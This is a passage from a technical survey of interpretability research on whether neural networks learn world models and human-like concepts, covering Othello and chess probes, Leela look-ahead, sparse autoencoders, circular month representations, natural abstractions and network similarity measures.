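Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this version had too few games to learn from, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Each model takes a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. The larger model has 16 layers, and 99.8 percent of its moves are legal.

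Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6 percent accuracy, against 74.7 percent for probes of an untrained network. Each square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six types of piece from either side. Accuracy peaked at layer 12, so the model finishes encoding the board fairly late.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal with and without the piece:

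| Larger model | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Intervention | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5 to 92.0 percent does not by itself show that the edit changed what the model encoded about the board. The starting figure was low because Karvonen deleted the piece that the model was most likely to move, so any edit that merely discouraged moves by that piece would also have raised the score. The two percentages in the bottom row are stronger evidence. More moves were legal without the piece than with it, so at least 6.6 percent of all moves must have been legal only without it, for example because another piece moved onto the vacated square. The unedited model almost never made a move that was illegal on the original board. Discouraging one piece from moving would not open its square to the others, so the edit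 must have changed what the model encoded about the square.

The edit wasn't clean, though. In Karvonen's example, deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct to the probes.

The model also encodes how strong the players are, which helps to predict the moves of human players. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding this vector had little effect in normal games, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. A plausible reason is that random moves resemble those of poor players, so the model predicts more poor moves.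 The probe classed 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill, which fits this explanation.

### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

The AlphaZero probes could not show whether the network looks ahead or only recognizes patterns in the current position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by intervening on Leela Chess Zero's network. They used a transformer version with one token per square and ran it without search.

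In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn must capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should encode the later rook move, and its choice should depend on those activations. The researchers expected to find this information on the squares involved in the move, because the network's final score for a move depends only on the activations at the piece's starting and destination squares.

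Their main method is activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for instance one with a piece added or removed. Then they ran it on the puzzle again, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's probability for the right move fell sharply, the replaced activations must have carried information it needed. The method works best if the two positions look alike but have different best moves, so the researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker version of the network.

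They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right first move. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example, counting each player's turn as a move) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Two other squares were bound to matter, the one the researchers had altered and the first move's destination. Of the remaining 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

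One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, but setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe modeled on this head predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

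Another experiment makes it less likely that the future destination matters for a simpler reason, such as h4 already being a weak point in Black's position. Some attention heads link squares that are a rook's move apart, and others do the same for bishops and knights. In the example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, which should hide what a rook would attack from there. There is no rook on h4 in the input position, so this should hardly matter unless the network's computation takes into account a rook moving there later. Across puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

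These results don't show how often Leela looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. Sacrifices are overrepresented among these puzzles. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the square where the first move ended. The study followed only the best line of play, so it doesn't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

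### A board or a collection of local rules

One objection to the Othello results is that the network may work out the board using many narrow rules that each cover a few squares, rather than a general procedure. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues found such "bags of heuristics" in Othello-GPT instead of a coherent world model. A world model is an internal account of the situation that produces the data, here the board and its rules.

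Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. If the network always computed the board first and then the legal moves, the correct moves should never appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. But from about the middle of the game, they often did. This was true even when the researchers required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that determine which moves are legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simple rules may be enough to predict them. The encoded board still affected the output at that stage. Edits to it after move 30 left an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without them.

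The objection is compatible with the interventions, which show that later layers use an encoded board, because it concerns how earlier layers compute that board. They could do so with thousands of local rules that work well in ordinary games but fail in unusual ones. *MetaOthello* (2026) offers a way to study such questions by defining a family of games on the same board with different rules for legal moves and for changing discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different positions, and a network that learns several of these games has to apply the right rules in each.

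### Tests for a coherent world model

The low rate of illegal moves is weaker evidence than it seems that the network represents the complete board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

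Two stricter tests compare the continuations that a network accepts after different sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same position, the network should accept the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different positions, and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the network should accept it after that sequence and reject it after the other (distinction). Continuations can be many moves long, so these tests can reveal errors that checking only the next move would miss.

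Their main example is a set of transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "East, North". One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from random routes:

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (legal differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% |

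Both models almost always chose a legal next turn. But when two routes led to the same place, the first model usually accepted different continuations after each. When random detours replaced 1 percent of its turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when detours replaced three quarters of its turns. In this case, a probe's high accuracy was little guide to how coherent a model's map was.

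The same tests support the main Othello result. Vafa and colleagues applied them to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after unexpected moves. The version trained on tournament games failed all these tests. The variety of the training sequences seems to matter more than their number. A third taxi model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, but all of them were close to the shortest, and it did about as badly.

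But a network can fail the compression test even if it encodes the board perfectly. The test counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step a probability above a threshold, here 1 percent. In human games, the way players reached a position is evidence of their skill, and Karvonen's chess model uses such evidence. A network might therefore give a weak move a probability of 2 percent after one history and 0.5 percent after another that leads to the same position. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on such thresholds. The failures after detours are harder to explain this way, since those routes and games actually became invalid.

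In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested what a network carries over to new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a small sample, and observed how the networks labeled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to games that reach the same board. The transformer did this no better than an untrained copy, and it was worse at separating different boards. It tended to give the same label to boards with the same legal moves. Its original training rewarded this, so it may use the board to find legal moves without relying on it in a new task. The paper also gives two figures for how often its networks' top move was legal, about 90 percent and nearly 100 percent. If the lower figure is right, the networks were much weaker than Othello-GPT.

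The most striking case in the paper is a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an *r*² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and never Newton's. For a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

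The network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but the comparison is not quite fair. A formula search returns a formula even when no simple one fits, so the strange results may reflect poor predictions rather than five separate laws. More importantly, a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. Training on orbits therefore gave the network little information about the planet's mass, which the other model received directly. The lack of information about mass can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, which the network could work out from the positions in its input. A better test would use the planet's acceleration, which the orbit determines without the planet's mass.

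## Concepts learned from human text, captions and labels

Othello-GPT's best results came from training on random games, so nobody's style of play could have shaped its encoding of the board. But most networks learn from material that people wrote, photographed or sorted. If such a network has an internal variable for trees or months, it may have copied the concept from the people who produced its training data. The match would then be little evidence of whether a learner without human guidance would arrive at the same concept.

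### How much people put into the data

Copying and discovery are hard to separate, because people have the concept of a tree partly because there are trees. One way to draw the line is to imagine the same world with different human habits. If a network would learn "tree" even from data that nobody had described, sorted or framed, it has discovered the concept. If it learns "tree" only because people treat trees as one kind of thing, it has copied it. Nobody can run this experiment in full, but kinds of training data differ in how much people contribute:

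| Training data | What people supply | Examples | What a match can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | The categories themselves | Scene classifiers | For a labeled category, only that training worked |
| Text and captions | Words, and what they mention together | Language models | The way people use words is enough to learn the concept |
| Photographs | Subject, framing and sorting | GANs | The concept helps to reproduce what people photograph |
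| Self-play | The rules of the game | AlphaZero, the Hex agent | The game itself can lead a learner to the concept |

The grade depends on the concept as well as the network. The scene classifier VGG-16 was trained with the label "ski resort" but no label for snow, yet some of its most important units for recognizing ski resorts matched snow. People imposed the concept of a ski resort, but the network learned to detect snow because this helps it recognize ski resorts. Learning about snow is therefore closer to discovery, although it still depended on people choosing ski resorts as a category.

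Photographers tend to keep whole objects in the frame, which may make a tree easier to separate from its background in photographs than in random views. Even self-play involves some human influence, since people invented chess and may have kept playing it because its winning ideas suit human minds.

The origin of a network's concepts matters for predicting what networks trained on other data will learn, but not for explaining that network's decisions. An explanation in terms of snow is accurate if the network uses the concept of snow, wherever that concept came from.

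### A sentiment unit and a Spider-Man unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described an early case of a concept learned from unlabeled text. They trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that it relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units.

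Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote new reviews made the reviews positive or negative, respectively. This confirms that the output depends on the unit, but the evidence is sample texts rather than a count, and some of the negative samples still contain praise.

The training reviews were unlabeled, but people write reviews to say whether they liked something, so sentiment was about as prominent in the data as an unlabeled concept can be. The network also did best on text like its training data. It beat earlier methods on film and product reviews but had no clear advantage on two other standard datasets, which test for subjectivity and for opinions more broadly.

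Training on captions can lead a model to connect things that look nothing alike. CLIP, an image system from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their accompanying text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and of spiders, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a unit that detects people in an older classifier responds to photographed faces but hardly to drawn ones. OpenAI compared the Spider-Man unit with a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name.

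The letters of "spider" don't resemble a spider, so CLIP must have learned to connect the word with the animal from the way people use the word. This connection also makes CLIP easy to fool. If someone attaches a written label to an object, CLIP may classify the object as whatever the label names. "A spider or a mention of one" therefore describes the Spider-Man unit better than "a spider is present". Adding a label changes the picture rather than the unit, so the resulting errors don't confirm that CLIP's answers depend on this particular unit. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reported similar units in transformers originally trained only on text.

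### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Radford and Goh both found concepts in single units. Superposition limits that approach in large language models, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead, as in the work on diffusion models.

They first run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations *h* of one layer. For each feature *i*, the autoencoder computes a coefficient,

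*s*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ),

and then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, *ĥ* = *s*₁*f*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ. Training adjusts the weights *w*, the constants *b* and the directions *f* to minimize, on average over the text,

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second, like the penalty on the chess probes' weights, pushes most coefficients to zero. Training must also keep each direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

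The earlier scheme that stores three concepts in two units makes a good example. Its three directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the units read (2, 0), measuring along each direction and cutting off at zero gives the coefficients 2, 0 and 0. With λ = 0.2, this compares with other choices as follows:

| Coefficients | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
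| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

The coefficients in the first two rows reproduce the activations equally well, because three equal arrows cancel out. The penalty favors the description with a single concept, and it also makes the best coefficient slightly too small. But if the network had stored the concepts with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the activations would still be (2, 0), and the autoencoder would still identify only one concept. The method assumes that few concepts are present at a time, and this assumption can't be tested from the activations alone.

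In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for many recognizable concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the bridge feature produced references to the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can affect the model's output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strength.

### Features shared between languages

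If a network trained on text learns concepts and not just words, "big" and its French and Chinese equivalents should have something in common inside it. Researchers can check this by circuit tracing, which describes a network's computation in terms of sparse features and follows how some features activate others. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) did this with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on models trained with different mixtures of languages. Equivalent questions in different languages activated shared features and passed through the same internal circuits. This happened even without English or any other dominant language in the training data, so the sharing doesn't depend on translating everything into English.

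The same study changed the language of the output by altering a small set of features in the final layers. This confirms that the model uses features that represent a language, but not that it uses the shared concepts, which the study didn't alter. *The Same but Different* (2025) found that English and Chinese models also use the same circuits for grammatical processes the two languages share.

If a model shares concepts between languages, it is unlikely to be merely copying text word by word. This sharing is weaker evidence that the concepts come from the world rather than from people, because speakers of different languages mostly talk about the same things and translate one another's texts.

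### Concepts that a language model can put into words

In July 2026, an Anthropic study of its Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did intervene on such concepts. It looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later. The title refers to a neuroscience theory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison by noting that people can describe and reason with only a small part of what happens in their brains.

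A small change to an activation spreads through the later layers and changes the model's score for every possible next token, at the current position in the text and at later ones. The researchers calculated this effect for every activation in a layer and averaged it over 1,000 texts, because an activation might promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. This gave them one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Measuring a layer's activations along these directions gives a ranked list of words, which they call a readout of the Jacobian lens.

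The researchers tested whether the model uses a concept by exchanging it for another. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although neither the text nor the answer contains it. If the activations consist of 3 times the "spider" direction, 0.5 times the "ant" direction and a remainder, the exchange makes them 0.5 times "spider" and 3 times "ant", with the same remainder. After such an exchange, the model answered 6.

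Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative produced the answer that matched the alternative in 70 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than replacing the answer directly. This suggests that the model computes the answer "8" from the concept "spider", rather than the "spider" direction already containing some of the answer.

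A single exchange, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the readout, especially numbers.

The method can also be used to intervene on a concept shared between languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while its readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This is one striking example, not a measured rate.

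Whether the model uses a concept can depend on the task, even when the concept is present. While the model read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in its readout regardless of what it had to do next. When the researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the replacement.

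These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses certain concepts, but they can hardly show that it discovered them. The lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can find only concepts that people already have a short name for. The researchers acknowledge that "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Some readouts made no sense to them.

The named directions also account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. For intermediate concepts such as "China", the researchers used an independent method to find the model's full representation, then split it into a part that the named directions can express and a remainder. The first part held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the remainder.

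Other tasks hardly depend on the named directions. When the model continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readout, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared and swapping them changed the answer. The model evidently uses line width in both cases, but it uses a form that the lens can put into words only when asked for the width.

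### Months and weekdays in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the months in one circle and the weekdays in another, though people rarely write that the months form a circle. A circle takes at least two directions, so a method that assigns one direction to each concept can miss it.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to the words that people use together. They begin with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers, called a vector. Multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding up the results gives approximately

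log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. The score is zero if the words meet as often as chance predicts, and negative if they meet less often.

Four seasons are enough to show how this leads to a circle. Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighboring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for winter, spring, summer and autumn reproduce all these scores exactly, and they lie on a circle in the right order. For twelve months, if the score depends only on how far apart two months are and falls with distance as it does in real text, the two largest components of month *m* are proportional to

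cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12).

Smaller components vary faster over the year. The predicted shapes closely match those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May", which has another meaning). Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their co-occurrences with each month are enough to recover the order. Using number words instead of these seasonal words did not recover it.

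This partly answers the copying objection. The model can infer the order of the months from remarks about skiing and hurricanes, without any sentence that puts two months in order. People wrote those remarks and divided the year into twelve months, but they didn't invent the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries. It derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of the twelve musical keys, from statistics that stay the same when every chord moves up or down by the same interval.

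Neither paper changes activations to test whether a model uses its circle. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, reported in May 2026 that moving activations along curved arrangements changes a model's behavior accordingly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more closely for weekdays, mainly in the model Llama 3.1 8B. If the circle is a continuous scale, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning, such as Monday night.

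They moved the activations around the circle in equal steps. When they did this near the end of the network, the output changed smoothly. When they did it early, at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, as if the model had seven separate states.

The gaps between the days didn't encode the time of day either. Mentioning a time moved a weekday's activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had about the same effect. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activations halfway towards the next or previous day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a different direction, which separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

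So the intervention shows that the weekday affects later computation, but not that the model uses a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate with them. Weekdays are discrete, though, so the result may differ for a concept that varies continuously, such as color.

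### Structure that nobody labeled

The networks developed structures for sentiment, months and weekdays that nobody had labeled. This partly answers the copying objection by ruling out copying from labels, but human text can carry a structure without naming it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) gives another example, a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "door", from perfect rhymes through "car" to "wire". (A sparse autoencoder splits this curve into features such as "words beginning with 'Port'".) The model was trained on text, not sound, but people write poems and lyrics that put rhyming words in matching places.

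Data without language allow a cleaner test. In the same article, Goodfire describes a network that learned to predict the next picture in a simulation of a car in a valley, given random pushes to the left or right. The pictures had no captions, and no person drove the car. The activations of the network's image encoder formed a curve on which neighboring points corresponded to the car's neighboring positions.

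Moving the activations along this curve made the car in the predicted picture move smoothly along the hill. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled pictures or made the car jump to another place. The intervention confirms that the network uses the curve. Points along the curve represent intermediate positions of the car, whereas points between weekdays don't represent intermediate values.

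The network learned "position of the car" without human words, but the task made this almost unavoidable. If the pictures differ only in where the car is, almost any smooth encoder, perhaps even an untrained one, will map them to a curve in order of position. The people who built the simulation had made position one of the few things that could vary. This case is therefore evidence that networks can use concepts nobody labeled, but weaker evidence that they would learn the same concepts as people in a complicated world.

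DNA is complicated data that people didn't write. Goodfire reports that one genomic model's activations arrange species according to the tree of life, the branching pattern of descent from common ancestors. Related species inherit similar DNA, so this pattern would be in the data even if no biologist had ever classified a species. If the training sequences carried no species names, a match would count as discovery by the definition given earlier. But biologists also build family trees from similarities in DNA, so to show that it learned more than sequence similarity, the model would have to match the tree better than a direct comparison of the sequences does. Goodfire mentions the result in a single sentence and describes no intervention, so it is unclear whether the model uses the tree to predict DNA.

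The company also says it found a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease as a curve in a model of epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA. Because nobody knew about the class, the model can't have copied it, but it also wasn't a human concept when the model learned it. The finding is therefore evidence that networks can discover structure in biological data, not that they discover concepts people already have.

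## Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

Separately trained networks should tend to learn the same concept if the world makes it useful, but usually won't if it is a quirk of one network's design. Comparing networks can therefore help to distinguish these two cases. It is less good at showing whether networks discovered a concept or copied it from people, since two networks may agree only because they learned from the same human material.

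### The argument from trees

The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in 2020 that tree units in image networks are more surprising than they seem, because a system can predict a forest very well without encoding "tree" in any simple way. For example, a program that simulates a forest particle by particle could predict when a branch will fall and where the seeds will land, but none of its variables would stand for a tree. Determining from the particles' positions whether a tree is present would require an enormously complicated formula.

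Trained networks often encode the concept of a tree simply. Bau and colleagues found units for trees in both a network that generates pictures of churches and one that classifies scenes, although nobody had built a variable for trees into either. Wentworth concluded that something in the structure of the world favors the concept.

His explanation is that most details of a tree stop mattering a short distance away. The exact position of a cell inside the trunk has some effect on the surrounding air, but the air's random motion soon obscures it. Only a short summary still matters to a distant observer, such as the tree's location, height and species. A network with limited capacity can predict distant things far more efficiently from this summary than from the details. The particle simulation doesn't need the summary because it keeps track of everything.

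The argument depends on the learner's limits as well as on the world, because a learner with enough memory and computing power could do without the concept. The evidence from these two networks is also narrow, since both were convolutional and learned from photographs of places.

Wentworth's general claim is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and it has three parts:

| Part | Claim | What would count against it |
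|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary much smaller than a full description | Many systems whose distant effects depend on most of their details |
| Human compatibility | These summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use | Summaries that networks share but people find alien |
| Convergence | Many different learners come to use roughly the same summaries | Equally capable networks that rely on different summaries |

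The first part is the easiest to accept. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a pressure gauge responds to little more than their average push. One of the other two parts could be true without the other, since networks might all learn the same summaries even if people never use them.

The hypothesis doesn't require every learner to have every concept. A network that has never seen snow need not have the concept, although it should learn it quickly once it sees some. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always attribute a disagreement between networks to differences in their training data.

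### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a precise condition for a summary to count as natural. They call such a summary a natural latent. (A latent here is a variable that nobody observes directly, not the latent vector of an image generator.) Suppose that the observations fall into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent of these parts if it meets two conditions:

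- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, *X*₁ contains no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

For example, a bent coin has an unknown probability *p* of landing heads, called its bias. Suppose someone flips it 2,000 times and gets 702 heads in the first thousand flips and 695 in the second. The first half alone gives an estimate for *p* of 0.702, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 0.014. The second half gives nearly the same estimate, so the bias meets the redundancy condition almost exactly. It also meets the mediation condition, because someone who already knows *p* learns nothing about the second half from the first, while someone who doesn't can use the first half to predict about 700 heads in the second.

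Other summaries of the flips fail at least one condition:

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | yes | yes, nearly |
| Whether the coin favors heads | no | yes, nearly |
| The complete list of flips | yes | no |
| The result of the first flip | no | no |

Knowing only that the coin favors heads is too little, because we can still use the first half of the flips to estimate whether *p* is closer to 0.7 or 0.9. The complete list of flips contains too much, since we can't infer the individual flips in the second half from those in the first.

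The two conditions explain why different learners might agree. Suppose two learners have the same correct expectations about the flips, but one uses a variable *M* that meets the mediation condition and the other uses a variable Λ that meets the redundancy condition. Then Λ is a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone. Given *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so Λ is independent of itself and therefore constant. This means that *M* determines Λ. If both variables meet both conditions, each learner can compute the other's variable from its own. The proof does not depend on how either learner works, and a version of it allows for small violations of the conditions.

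However, the result covers only what information a natural latent contains, not how a network encodes it. The odds of heads, *p*/(1 − *p*), contain the same information as the bias *p*, so one network might encode the bias and another the odds. A linear probe for *p* could then succeed on the first and do worse on the second. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained network will compute a natural latent, since a network with enough room could store the whole list of flips. Many situations have no natural latent. For example, with only ten flips in each half, the standard error would be about 0.14, so neither half would give a precise estimate of the bias.

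In a 2023 critical review, Lang, Chan and Jenner argued that the theorems available at the time did not establish the main claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Later work on natural latents gives clear conditions under which two learners must agree, but whether "tree" meets those conditions, and whether networks find such variables, remain empirical questions.

Another objection is that there may be several good ways to summarize the same thing. The two lamp networks in the first section gave identical answers but computed different intermediate variables. A weaker form of the hypothesis, which allows for this, is that there are few useful abstractions and each learner ends up with some of them. If so, overlap between networks would be common, but not guaranteed for any particular concept.

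Networks may learn the same concepts because they share a design, training data or a training method, rather than because the concepts reflect the world. The design of convolutional networks, for example, favors repeated local patterns whatever the pictures show. AlphaZero's concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but both runs used the same design and method. A better test compares networks that differ in design, data and training method.

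### Matching units and joining networks

One way to compare networks is to look for matching units. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and paired units across networks by how strongly their activations correlated. Only some units had close counterparts in other networks.

Another way to compare two networks is to join them, a technique known as model stitching. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes how Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015. They ran an image through the first layers of one network, converted the activations with a newly trained linear layer, and passed them to the later layers of another network. This worked even when one network had learned from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, and the other from photographs of places.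 Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels also work well when stitched to networks trained with labels.

Stitching shows more than a correlation between units, because the second network has to compute its answer from what it receives. But the connecting layer can rearrange activations freely, so the two networks may have no units in common. A successful stitch also doesn't guarantee a close internal match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function although their internal representations did not match.

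In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found single units that responded to the same patterns in a range of vision models with different designs, tasks and training data. They called these units Rosetta Neurons. This is closer to what Wentworth's argument requires than finding a tree unit in each of two networks, because they identified the shared units by comparing the models directly. But the search selects only units that match, so it doesn't show what share of a network's concepts other networks have.

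### How to score the similarity of two networks

To compare whole layers, researchers give two networks the same items and check whether both place the same items close together. In one measure, mutual nearest neighbors, they find each item's neighbors in each network, which are the *k* other items with the most similar activations. The score is the average share of these neighbors that the two networks have in common.

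Suppose that an image network receives photographs of five things and a language network receives captions of the same photographs. To keep the example small, each network has a single activation, and *k* is 2:

| Item | Image network | Two nearest | Language network | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0 | pine, cottage | 0 | cottage, pine | 2 |
| Pine | 1 | oak, cottage | 5 | cottage, car | 1 |
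| Cottage | 4 | pine, oak | 2 | oak, pine | 2 |
| Car | 9 | truck, cottage | 9 | truck, pine | 1 |
| Truck | 10 | car, cottage | 10 | car, pine | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbors, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average, though, because each item's two neighbors come from only four candidates. In general, the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items with *k* neighbors each.

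Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items instead of only the nearest ones. It first subtracts each activation's average over all items. For every pair of items, it then multiplies their activations together and adds up the products, which gives one table of similarities *K* for the first network and another, *L*, for the second. The score is

Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

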